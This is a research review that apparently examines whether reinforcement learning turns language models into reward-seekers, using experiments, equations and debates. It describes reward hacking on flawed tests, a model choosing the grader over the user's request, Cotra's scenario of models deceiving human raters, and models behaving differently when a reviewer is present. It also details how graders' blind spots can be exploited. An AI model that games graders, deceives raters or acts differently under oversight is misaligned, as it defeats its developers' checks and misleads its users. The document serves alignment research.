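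People could also read too much into the words. Turner notes that "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in the pretraining text. It could also be a sincere plan to get reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### An experiment with only honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether reasoning can change a model's later behaviour even when every training example ends in the right action. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems with the test cases included in the prompt. One test case in each problem was wrong, and the model could pass it only by special-casing its code, which means making the code return a particular output for a particular input. The researchers counted this as a hack.

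They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They had the model solve the problems under a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. It told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, because otherwise it would not be rewarded. According to a language model that acted as judge, 28% of the solutions were hacks.
2. They removed the hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem so that they could select honest ones, and then filtered out any hacks that remained. Azarbal also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
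3. They trained the model to reproduce these examples, including the reasoning, with the system prompt deleted. The honest solutions now appeared to be responses to an ordinary request.

One of the problems is to find the smallest of three integers, but a test wrongly gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model notices the mistake and considers adding a condition to get round it, but decides to write the correct logic first. Its final code calls Python's built-in minimum function. Because the code doesn't cheat, the example stays in the training set, along with the thought of cheating.

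Many of the examples contain no such reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues found that in the final data, the model mentioned test cases in 50% of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. When Azarbal drew ten examples at random, she judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

The researchers then tested the model on new problems of the same kind, both with and without the system prompt that encouraged hacking. After training on the honest solutions with that prompt deleted, the model hacked significantly more than before. When the researchers left the prompt in the training data, the hack rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

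Training on the honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt left in. A commenter pointed out that this comparison is uneven, since a model trained on hacks with instructions to hack may learn to hack only when told to. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted produced the most hacking.

### Why did hacking rise?

Azarbal and colleagues considered two explanations. The model may have learned to think about passing the tests, which made it hack. Or the cause may have been subliminal learning, in which one model's output passes on a trait to another through patterns with no apparent connection to that trait. Subliminal learning usually works best when both models derive from the same original, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini,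 which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, training with the prompt deleted led to more hacking than training with the prompt left in. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was at least partly responsible, though subliminal learning may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

A simple calculation suggests why the starting rate of hacking matters. When a model learns by imitation, the average push on a thought's $z$ is $q-p$, where $q$ is how often the thought appears in the data and $p$ is how often the model would produce it unprompted. Suppose a model would state an intention to pass the tests in 10% of its own rollouts, and the intention appears in 32% of the rollouts in the data. The push on the intention is then +0.22. The data contain no hacks, so if the model already hacks 5% of the time, the direct push on hacking is only −0.05.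 If it hacks 60% of the time, the push is −0.60, which could easily outweigh the effect of the reasoning. One commenter asked whether the effect of the honest solutions would prevail with enough training, and that remains open.

The experiment lacks an important control, training on the code with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose, the thoughts could not be the cause. Azarbal agreed this would be a very informative test. The researchers had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where they could identify hacks without a judge, so mislabelled examples are an unlikely explanation. They had not tried other kinds of task.

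The result does not show that accurate grading causes models to hack in ordinary reinforcement learning. Thoughts about tests were common in the data because the researchers used a special prompt to elicit them, then hid that prompt during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model is updated on the same prompt it responded to. If thinking about special-casing sometimes leads to special-casing, and the grader catches every case, rollouts with such thoughts score worse on average, so the reward gap is negative and the thoughts become rarer. Azarbal and colleagues wrote that their procedure was almost certainly not the reason that leading models hacked. They worried that some other training procedure might make a model reason more about hacking, in which case even a perfect hack detector might not prevent an increase in hacking.

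The experiment supports the link between a thought and an action, because training that made a kind of reasoning more common also made the matching behaviour more common, although no training example contained that behaviour. The experiment did not measure whether the model hacked because it expected a better score, so it cannot show that the model had become a reward-seeker.

Turner took the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action. One commenter objected that although training on a line of reasoning clearly makes the model write that reasoning more often, it need not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. The update makes those tokens more probable through whatever change in the weights does so most easily. A model might learn to write sentences about passing tests without acquiring whatever concern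 lay behind them. The rise in hacking suggests that GPT-4o-mini learned more than how to write such sentences, but the internal change could still have been a new habit of special-casing.

### Reaching new tasks and going unspoken

If a model were concerned with the grader only on one type of coding problem, that concern would be a narrow goal at most. It could spread because a network uses the same weights for every task. Zabounidis and colleagues studied this kind of spread in game-playing agents. The action "descend" achieves nothing in a corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the network represents the corridor and the staircase at its end in similar ways, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. In their networks, the correlation between such representations was between 0.4 and 0.8. Similarly, reinforcing a thought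 about the grader on one task could make it more likely on others, and suppressing it on one task could make it less likely on others.

Thoughts about graders won't spread between tasks if the model learns to tell the tasks apart. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a model whose training on tasks marked 2025 left it performing badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. A model could similarly learn to think about graders only when a prompt looks like a training exercise. Even where these thoughts spread, they have to compete with habits that work well on each task, as discussed in a later section.

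A lasting goal would also have to guide the model when the model writes nothing about it. Written reasoning is unreliable evidence of such a goal, because models often hack without mentioning it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In 404 (59%) of the 681 runs that two automated judges classed as reward hacking, the agents' own text identified the shortcut or questioned its validity. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder acknowledged the hack in about 70% of confirmed cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 0.4% and Gemma-3-12B in none.

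A silent hack can come about in two ways. The model may still represent what the grader rewards and act on it without writing it down. Or it may have needed the thought to find the hack at first, but training then strengthened the hack directly until the model no longer needed the thought. In the second case, reinforcement has turned reward-seeking back into a habit. If the prompt then showed different tests, a model with the habit would keep using the old hack, like the lever network that keeps pulling left, while a silent reward-seeker would switch to a new one on its first attempt.

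## When does thinking about the grader earn more reward than thinking about the task?

Training makes reasoning about the grader more common only if the rollouts that contain it score better than the rest. Guessing at the tests leaves a model less reasoning to spend on the problem, and it earns no extra reward if the grader is perfectly accurate. But if the grader has blind spots, a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to write something the grader accepts, and thinking about what the grader checks helps the model work out what to write.

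### Where graders go wrong

Unit tests try only some inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one, researchers expanded the tests for a set of Python problems 80-fold, and models' measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. In another, an attacking program tried to get a patch known to be wrong past the tests for real software bugs. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep revising.

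Reward models and language-model judges have a different weakness, in that they respond to how an answer looks. On one set of maths problems, a language-model judge produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers it accepted), while a rule-based checker produced none. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a network that scored its individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained.

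Human raters can miss errors of both kinds. They also can't check some work at all, such as a long proof or advice whose results will take years to appear. In those cases, they reward work that seems good to them.

### Playing to the rater

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra bases an argument about AI takeover on the mistakes of human raters. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of task, mostly using human ratings, and takes only simple safety measures. The model learns how its training works, including the psychology of its raters. Because the raters make systematic errors, a deceptive answer will sometimes score higher than an honest one. Training therefore favours a model that deceives raters when doing so scores higher over one that is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

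In some of her examples, the model lies outright because the rater is wrong about the facts. In milder ones, it could flatter the rater or lean towards the rater's politics. It could also make a supply chain more efficient from day to day but more likely to fail in a rare crisis, a risk the rater won't notice.

Cotra doubts that hiring better raters would remove the incentive to trick them, though it would change which tricks work. In the *Appendices* to the essay, she considers having sixth-graders rate how honestly the model talks to third-graders, ninth-graders rate how it talks to sixth-graders, and so on. The hope is that the model learns to be honest with everyone, because the raters always know more than the people it is talking to. But the series has to end with the best raters the company can find, and the model can tailor its answers to them. If the Catholic Church had trained a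 model in the 1400s with only its brightest scholars as raters, the model would still have lost reward for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra thinks that asking the model to prove its claims would help in mathematics and physics, but much less in economics or policy, where persuasive arguments are often wrong.

She concludes that honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more.

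The main reply came from a reader in the comments, who argued that the pressure would be very weak. Working out what raters like is not very complicated, so a model will have learned habits that please them well before it understands its training. From then on, thinking about reward would raise its score only in rare cases, such as operator error. Cotra answered that the pressure is continuous. She thinks that in basically every complex task, a model could do slightly better by considering the reward and being a little less than forthright, for example by covering up small flaws in its work. The reader found this fairly convincing.

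Cotra also considers whether training might favor honesty because it is simpler to find. She accepts that this could be enough if honesty earned almost as much reward, but she expects it to earn significantly less. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much less reward honesty would earn.

### How large a blind spot has to be

Suppose a model can approach a set of tasks in two ways. Task-focused reasoning solves a share $s$ of them and scores 0 on the rest. Grader-directed reasoning solves a slightly smaller share, $s-c$, because it uses up some of the model's effort. But when it fails to solve a task, the grader accepts the work anyway with probability $q$. Its mean reward is then $s-c+q(1-s+c)$, and subtracting $s$ gives the reward gap:

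$$g = q(1-s+c)-c$$

With $s=0.60$, $c=0.02$ and $q=0.20$, the gap is $0.20\times 0.42-0.02$, or +0.064. The gap in the earlier example was 0.02, so grader-directed reasoning would spread about three times as fast here. If the grader has no blind spots, $q$ is 0 and the gap is −0.02, so this reasoning becomes rarer.

The gap is zero when $q=c/(1-s+c)$. This break-even value depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. The table keeps $c$ at 0.02.

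| Share of tasks solved by task-focused reasoning | Break-even $q$ | Gap when $q$ is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | +0.144 |
| 60% | 4.8% | +0.064 |
| 80% | 9.1% | +0.024 |
| 95% | 28.6% | −0.006 |

Exploiting a flaw in the grader earns a model extra reward only on tasks it would otherwise fail, so the same flaw matters most on hard tasks. One result in Gupta and Joshi's survey fits this. Some models trained with reinforcement learning had to find general rules in logic problems, but the grader checked only whether their answers gave the right labels. One of the models listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard problems.

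A value of 20% for $q$ is plausible, since the attacking program got a wrong patch accepted on its first attempt on 18.4% of tasks. But that program's purpose was to find such patches. A model in ordinary training would first have to think of looking for them, and it often can't see the tests.

The calculation also qualifies Cotra's claim that a few opportunities are enough to make playing the training game the best strategy. Suppose 1% of tasks offer an opportunity to turn a score of 0 into a 1, and looking for opportunities lowers the solve rate by two percentage points. Looking then gains the model 0.01 on average and loses it 0.02, so it does better not to look. Cotra has in mind a model that understands its raters so well that looking barely lowers its solve rate. If that is true of the model, rare opportunities are enough.

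### Errors that pay without any thought

A grader can accept a lot of wrong work without making grader-directed reasoning worthwhile, because the benefit depends on how much more often wrong work passes when the model has thought about the grader. The formula assumes that task-focused reasoning never benefits from the grader's mistakes, but a grader can accept honest errors too. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong answers whatever the model was thinking about. Task-focused reasoning then earns $0.60+0.20\times 0.40=0.68$ and grader-directed reasoning earns $0.58+0.20\times 0.42=0.664$, a gap of −0.016. If the grader instead accepts 10% of honest errors and 20% of wrong answers that aim at its blind spots, the gap is +0.024.

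If thinking about the grader solves fewer tasks than thinking about the task, random grading errors can't make it earn more reward unless the grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy rewards, measures a grader's quality by $J$, the probability that it accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the answer looks like, a way of reasoning that solves two percentage points fewer tasks earns $0.02J$ less reward. Noise lowers $J$, which shrinks this gap.

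Experiments showing that training can succeed with a noisy grader are weak evidence that it can succeed with a grader that has blind spots. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped test results at random and drew new flips each time a task came up again. A grader with a blind spot accepts the same wrong program every time, and the paper's controlled experiments did not include such persistent errors.

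*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested persistent errors directly by training two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 basic Python problems. One version got its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from about a hundred newer tests per problem. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang checked every apparently wrong answer they had rewarded and judged that just under half were bad code. In the rest, the two sets of tests disagreed about code that was not clearly wrong. The share of apparently wrong answers that were rewarded was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and never grew. The untrained model made the same mistakes. On new problems, the model trained on the original tests ended only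 0.20 points behind the model trained on the other set. Gaps in the original tests seem to have rewarded errors the model was already making. The share did not grow in two other small models either, though larger models or longer training could give different results.

A model can also learn to exploit a grader's blind spot without thinking about it. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its real accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn the exploit. Across these experiments, the damage tracked how much the trigger raised the reward, multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start of training. This is similar to the rule for how fast a thought spreads, but here training can reinforce the word itself, so thinking about the grader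 helps only when the model has to work out what will pass.

### Higher scores for good work

Thinking about the grader can also earn more reward when the grader never accepts bad work. A user who asks for a median function may not say what it should do with an empty list. Returning nothing and raising an error are both reasonable, but a test may accept only one. A model that considers which one the tests probably accept will pass more often than a model that picks at random. Thinking about what the user would want could help just as much, so the advantage depends on whether the model has better clues about the tests or about the user. In coding, the clues are often about the tests. Højmark and colleagues chose coding for their measurements partly because it tends to be clear in coding tasks what the grader checks.

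The thought can also improve the work. Thinking "The tests probably include an empty list" can lead the model to handle empty lists, which the user also wants. This makes $c$ negative in the formula. If thinking about the tests raises the solve rate by two percentage points, the gap is +0.02 even though $q$ is 0.

Graders that reject correct answers create a similar advantage. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers because of their form, and a model can avoid this by thinking about the form the grader expects. Task-focused reasoning then earns $0.60\times 0.95=0.57$, while grader-directed reasoning earns 0.58 despite solving fewer problems. This is a blind spot too, but a model that works around it still gives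 its developers the correct answers they wanted.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities that came before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, which includes most reasoning about the grader. Metagaming became more common on tests of engineering ability and on tests of alignment, which fits the explanations above. In some settings, it increased while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training remained very low.

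If few hacks were succeeding, exploiting blind spots probably wasn't the main reason for the increase, though some hacks may have gone undetected. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may be broadly useful for getting reward, but they did not compare the scores of rollouts with and without it. The thoughts could also have spread from a few tasks where they increased reward to many where they made no difference.

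More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity that represented the grader and altered the model's activity to counteract it. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The pattern was therefore probably helping the model score well, although such interventions can also disrupt other abilities. The drop in reward also doesn't show whether the model used the representation to do better work or to exploit the grader's blind spots.

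### Which tasks prompt thoughts about the grader

The calculation predicts more grader-directed reasoning on hard tasks than on easy ones, and OpenAI's informal observations match this. When readers asked about ordinary work such as fixing bugs in a codebase, one of the researchers replied that the model often seemed just as preoccupied with what the grader wanted and might check. It speculated about hidden tests and how the grader was probably built. On very simple Python problems, it did almost none of this. Zhang used problems of this simple kind, so the lack of learned exploitation there is weak evidence about harder work.

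Factors other than difficulty also matter. The researchers also saw almost no such reasoning when they asked the model vague research questions in a single message, such as how to improve systems that handle both images and text. These questions are open-ended, but nothing in them suggests that an answer must pass a definite check.

Clear permission also seems to make thoughts about the grader rarer. In one set of about a hundred tasks, the user allowed an action that might otherwise look alarming, such as changing security settings. The model reasoned at length about grading in only one of them, which asked for a convincing phishing email for a training course. The researcher guessed that a model trained by scoring its results follows instructions when they are clear, and reasons about the grader when it is unclear what a good answer would be.

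In another test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the model conflicting incentives. They told it that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its developers from deploying it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. It did not increase in a second version, where a score below the threshold would block deployment and doing well therefore had no drawback.

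### What closing blind spots would achieve

A better grader can reverse the gap even if it isn't perfect. In the example with a 60% solve rate, lowering $q$ from 20% to 2% changes the gap from +0.064 to about −0.012. Training would then make grader-directed reasoning rarer, as long as that reasoning still lowered the solve rate.

The decline could be slow. With a gap of −0.02, grader-directed reasoning would take as long to fall from half of all rollouts to 1% as it took to climb in the earlier example. The decline stops if the model learns to think about the grader so briefly that doing so no longer lowers its reward. If thoughts about the grader improve the model's work, accurate grading makes them more common.

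A fix may also stop working as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi report on a grader with no answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from stronger ones. In the calculation, this means $q$ can rise during training even if nobody changes the grader. Fixes can introduce new errors too. When language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. A model that faces such tests has a new reason to guess what they check for.

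The more thorough tests in Zhang's experiment barely improved results on new problems, so developers who judge a grader by how capable it makes the model may see little reason to write such tests.

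## When does reward-seeking beat habits learned for each task?

Thinking about reward can give a model an early advantage when the grader has blind spots, but the advantage may not last. During training, the model also develops habits for each kind of task, such as handling empty lists in coding problems. Once those habits earn full reward, thinking about the grader earns nothing extra, and training stops making it more common. Whether reward-seeking wins out therefore depends partly on whether it improves faster than the habits do.

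### Selection among patterns of thought

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model. It describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the system's behaviour, such as a goal, a rule of thumb or a habit of guessing at tests. Training acts on behaviour, so a pattern gains influence when it causes the behaviour that training strengthens.

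In the earlier example of the mistaken median test, training strengthens the pattern "work out what the test requires" and a fixed habit of returning the lower of the two middle values equally.

Selection alone can't distinguish between patterns that cause the same behaviour. A reward-seeking goal, a long-term plan that depends on good scores and a set of task-specific habits might all do equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up essay by Mallen, attributes which one emerges to "implicit priors", which are properties other than reward that favour one pattern over another. For example, training may reinforce a widely applicable pattern in more circumstances. A goal of scoring well applies to every task, including the many where a habit of handling empty lists is irrelevant.

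The behavioural selection model doesn't quantify this advantage. It also leaves out changes an AI system might make to its own goals by reflecting on them.

### Two kinds of rollout

*Physics of RL* turns the idea into equations. Its author sorts rollouts into two branches. In one, the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that seek reward, $S$ their mean reward and $L$ the mean reward of the rest. The author calls $S$ the reward-seeking skill and $L$ the local skill, because habits learned on one task may be little use on another. The model's mean reward on a task is then

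$$\bar R = pS+(1-p)L$$

and the reward gap is $S-L$. Each of the three quantities depends on a number that training can adjust, through the same S-shaped curve as before: $p=\sigma(z)$, $S=\sigma(x)$ and $L=\sigma(y)$, with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If training follows the gradient of mean reward, these numbers change at the rates

$$\dot z=\alpha_z\,p(1-p)(S-L)$$
$$\dot x=\alpha_x\,p\,S(1-S)$$
$$\dot y=\alpha_y\,(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

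The equation for $z$ is the earlier rule for how a single thought spreads, except that the reward gap now changes during training. The other two equations describe practice. If only 1% of rollouts seek reward, the reward-seeking skill gets 1% of the practice and the local skill gets 99%.

The constants $\alpha_z$, $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are learnabilities, which measure how strongly each quantity responds to training. Both skills can eventually reach 1, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage. If reward-seeking is rare at the start, it has to become common before the habits catch up.

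On a single task, this can happen in two ways. One is that reward-seeking rollouts score better from the start and the habits improve slowly. Suppose $S$ starts at 60%, $L$ at 20% and $p$ at 1%. While $p$ is small, the reward-seeking skill barely changes, but $L$ rises towards it and the gap closes. Over this period, $1/p$ falls at a rate of roughly $\alpha_z$ times the gap. It starts at 100, so reward-seeking takes off only if the gap, added up over time and multiplied by $\alpha_z$, exceeds about 100 before it closes. With $\alpha_y=1$, the accumulated gap is

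$$K=\int_{L_0}^{S_0}\frac{S_0-L}{L^2(1-L)^2}\,dL\approx 1.86$$

where $S_0$ and $L_0$ are the starting values. The learnability of thinking about reward would therefore have to be about 54 times that of the habits. If the two are equal, $p$ rises only from 1% to about 1.02% before the habits catch up, and then it falls.

Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if its skill is very easy to learn. When $S$ and $L$ start out equal, $S$ pulls ahead only if $\alpha_x p$ is greater than $\alpha_y(1-p)$. With $p$ at 1%, the model would have to learn more than 99 times as much from each reward-seeking rollout as from an ordinary one. Once $S$ is ahead, $p$ rises, so the model practices reward-seeking more often and the lead grows.

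A commenter on the essay suggested that reward-seeking might be easy to learn because reasoning about reward could help a model discover effective strategies sooner and apply what it learned on one task to others. The commenter added that motives tied to a particular task might do better, because they make the best strategies for that task more obvious.

### Why more varied training could tip the balance

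Few patterns are likely to be 54 or 99 times as learnable as their rivals on a single task. But developers train language models on many tasks, and what a model learns on one can affect its behaviour on others. The essay calls this transfer. Let $\tau_{ij}$ be the fraction of an update on task $j$ that carries over to task $i$, with $\tau_{ii}=1$. The frequency of reward-seeking on task $i$ then changes according to

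$$\dot z_i=\alpha_z\sum_j \tau_{ij}\,p_j(1-p_j)(S_j-L_j)$$

The two skills have similar equations with their own transfer rates. If there are $N$ tasks with identical starting values and the same transfer rate $\tau$ between any two, the sum simplifies. Training on all of them has the same effect as training on a single task with a larger learnability:

$$\alpha^{\text{eff}}=\alpha\,[1+(N-1)\tau]$$

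More varied training therefore helps whatever transfers best. Suppose the tendency to think about reward transfers at a rate of 0.5 and neither skill transfers. This might be roughly right if every task has a grader but each needs its own techniques. With equal learnabilities and the same starting skills as before, reward-seeking beats the task-specific habits when $1+0.5(N-1)$ exceeds about 54, which takes roughly 107 tasks. Lower starting frequencies require more tasks.

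| Share of rollouts that seek reward at the start | Approximate number of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 107 |
| 0.1% | 1,075 |
| 0.01% | 10,760 |

Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the number of tasks needed for it to beat habits learned for each task by about ten. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this relationship is almost exactly a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports such a near-straight line and calls it a scaling law. It would mean that developers could make reward-seeking much rarer before reinforcement learning and still end up with a reward-seeker, if they also made training varied enough.

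The author also simulated tasks that differ from one another. Each task was a point in an abstract space, and transfer between tasks fell as the distance between them grew. Starting skills and learnabilities varied at random. The simulations covered up to 10,000 tasks and three arrangements of the points, one of them in 100 dimensions. All three gave a similar, nearly straight line. However, the author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to make the results comparable, so the slopes are meaningful but the number of tasks is not.

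Reward-seeking can win in the same way if its skill is more learnable. With equal starting skills, equal learnabilities and $p$ at 1%, reward-seeking pulls ahead once there are more than 197 tasks, if its skill transfers at 0.5 and the local skill doesn't transfer.

The thresholds depend heavily on how good the habits are at the start. If $L$ starts at 50% instead of 20%, the gap is smaller and closes sooner, so $K$ falls to about 0.08. This raises the number of tasks needed at a starting frequency of 1% from 107 to about 2,465. The result fits the earlier finding that blind spots matter most on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail.

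### Habits may not be so narrow

The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that task habits don't transfer. If they transfer at a rate of just 0.02, thinking about reward gains at most a 25-fold advantage in effective learnability, because $0.5/0.02=25$. Adding more tasks can never raise that advantage to 54.

Turner had already questioned this kind of argument in 2022. He accepted that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward on many tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, while reinforcing each task-specific habit on only a few. But such a curriculum selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, as in his example of the red goal. A general disposition to work out what the user wants applies to as many tasks as a disposition to work out what the grader wants. The two-branch model groups the disposition about the user with the local habits,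 even though it is general.

A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well across tasks too, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. So the argument from variety better explains why training might favour general ways of working over narrow ones than why it would favour reward-seeking in particular. If thinking about the user and thinking about the grader transfer equally well, which one training favours depends on other differences, such as how often the grader's scores depart from what the user wants.

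Evidence on how far dispositions transfer is mixed. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied models that behaved differently when a file in their working environment indicated that a reviewer was present. Reinforcement learning in one of three environments strengthened this disposition, and the researchers then tested the models in the other two. The disposition transferred in all 24 combinations of trained model and new environment. The average strength of the effect ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 across pairs of environments, well above the control. The effect also appeared when a single sentence in the system prompt replaced the file. This suggests that a disposition can spread well beyond the tasks that reinforced it, but these models were specially built, and the study didn't compare how well dispositions and skills transfer.

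Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which varied training did not generalise. They trained it on three of six kinds of task, and it learned to refuse the other three. They had deliberately given the model separate ways of responding to different sets of tasks, and training selected one that worked only on the three kinds used in training. Training on more kinds of task therefore need not produce a disposition that applies to all tasks, if the starting model already contains one suited to the training set.

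### Costs, and skills that depend on each other

*Physics of RL* lists several unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that every rollout either seeks reward or doesn't, that a single number describes how strongly the model tends to seek reward on each task, that the effects of other tasks simply add up, and that practice at one skill never improves the other.

That last assumption seems particularly doubtful. A model that has worked out which outputs will pass a test still has to write code that produces them. If it has learned to write better code in ordinary rollouts, its reward-seeking rollouts should improve too. The author suggests a version in which reward-seeking benefits from local habits but the habits don't benefit from reward-seeking. Reward-seeking would then win more easily, because the habits could not catch up so quickly.

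One of the commenters drew the opposite conclusion. If reward-seeking depends heavily on task skill, the model may gain little by also learning it, because effort spent reasoning about reward would do more good if spent on improving the task skill. The commenter wanted the analysis to account for the effort each strategy takes, and noted that this could also favour reward-seeking. Learning a separate habit for every task takes a lot of effort, and one general strategy might do the same job with less.

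In the original equations, both skills can reach 1, so the gap between them vanishes and reward-seeking stays as common as it has become. But if thinking about reward carries a lasting penalty and the grader has no blind spots, the gap turns negative once the habits are nearly perfect, and further training makes reward-seeking rarer again. The outcome therefore depends on how long training continues as well as how varied it is.

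### How much the starting point decides

The research group Geodesic studies how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the result. To study this, Young and a colleague use a toy setup in which a model chooses between fixed strategies and training changes only how often it uses each one. In one case, an honest strategy solves 80% of tasks, a hack always gets full reward, and a third strategy earns less than either.

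If the honest strategy and the hack are equally common at the start, the model learns to hack. If the hack starts much rarer, the model first learns the honest strategy and can look well behaved for a long time. But with enough training the hack takes over, because it still earns more reward. By the earlier equation, a hack with a reward gap of 0.2 takes about 540 average updates to reach half of all rollouts if it starts in 1% of them, and about 5,060 if it starts in 0.1%. Making the hack rarer at the start therefore delays it, but whether the delay is long enough depends on when the developer stops training.

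Chance also affects the outcome. In Young's simulations with few rollouts per update, some runs sampled the hack early and learned it, even when the smooth equations predicted honest behaviour after the same amount of training.

Young also considers two motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Three simulated runs started with different mixtures of the two and performed indistinguishably during training. Outside training, only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well. Training could not correct the other two runs because both motives earned the same reward.

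*Rate or Fate?* makes a stronger claim about strategies that tie for the highest reward, which is that one of them eventually takes over completely. The paper treats each recurring way of solving a problem as a mode. If $y_i$ is mode $i$'s share of the correct answers, then in its model of GRPO

$$\dot y_i=\kappa\,y_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

when the grader is accurate. Suppose three modes have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The sum of squares is 0.345, so the two larger modes both grow at first and the smallest shrinks. As the largest mode grows, the sum rises above the share of the middle one, which then shrinks as well. If reward-seeking and task-focused reasoning were equally good in every way, whichever began as the more common would win.

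This takeover may be slow. The factor $\kappa$ sets the speed of the competition. It falls towards zero as wrong answers disappear, because groups without failures produce no update. A model that quickly learns to pass nearly everything could therefore keep a mixture of motives for a long time.

How much the starting point matters also depends on the training algorithm. *Rate or Fate?* derives a second version of the dynamics, with a penalty for moving the updated policy far from the current one. In this version, the push on $z$ no longer contains the factor $p(1-p)$ that holds back rare behaviour, and modes with equal reward keep their relative shares. If only this changed in the earlier example, the threshold for reward-seeking would be about 23 tasks if it started in 1% of rollouts, 35 if it started in 0.1%, and 47 if it started in 0.01%. The threshold would grow with the logarithm of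 the rarity, so the near-straight line on logarithmic axes would disappear.

Both sets of equations assume that training adjusts the frequency of each strategy separately. In large models, training instead changes shared weights, using optimisers that rescale each step. Young lists as an open question how describing the policy differently would affect the results. Until someone tests this, the slope of the scaling law has been shown only for one simplified update rule, and it would be unwise to use it to estimate how rare reward-seeking has to be before training.

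### What nobody has measured

No published study of a production training run reports the numbers needed to apply these models. The starting frequency of reward-seeking is the easiest to estimate, though some of it may not appear in written reasoning. Researchers would also need to track the mean reward of rollouts with and without reward-seeking on the same tasks as both kinds of rollout improve. Nobody has measured how quickly reward-seeking and task-specific habits improve with equal practice, or how much of each carries over to other tasks. Even the number of tasks is uncertain, since a thousand similar coding problems might count as only a few different tasks.

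Researchers have made more progress on measuring what training produces. Tests like OpenAI's, which change a model's beliefs about its grader, can show that reward-seeking has emerged but not why it beat the alternatives.

*Physics of RL* argues that testing the equations on existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult because too many things change at once. It proposes experiments on small models instead. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives an advantage, then use fine-tuning to make such reasoning common enough to study. They would train the model on each task separately and measure how far its skills and its reasoning about reward spread to the other tasks. Finally, they would train it on larger and larger sets of tasks to see whether reward-seeking wins from lower starting frequencies as the sets grow. It would also be useful to test a version of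 the model that starts with an equally general habit of reasoning about what the user wants, since the two-branch equations can't predict whether that habit or reward-seeking would win.

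## Do models trained by reinforcement learning act on what they believe the grader wants?

As the median function example showed, a reward-seeker and a model that serves its user write the same code when the tests are correct. Researchers can tell them apart only when the model believes the grader rewards something different from what the user wants.

In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but a block of metadata after the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training decided to satisfy the grader and returned 4. The researchers picked this transcript because it is so clear. But much written reasoning about graders moves between several considerations, so nobody can tell which one determined the answer. The researchers therefore changed what models believe about their graders and measured how much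 the models' behaviour changed to match.

### Giving a model false beliefs

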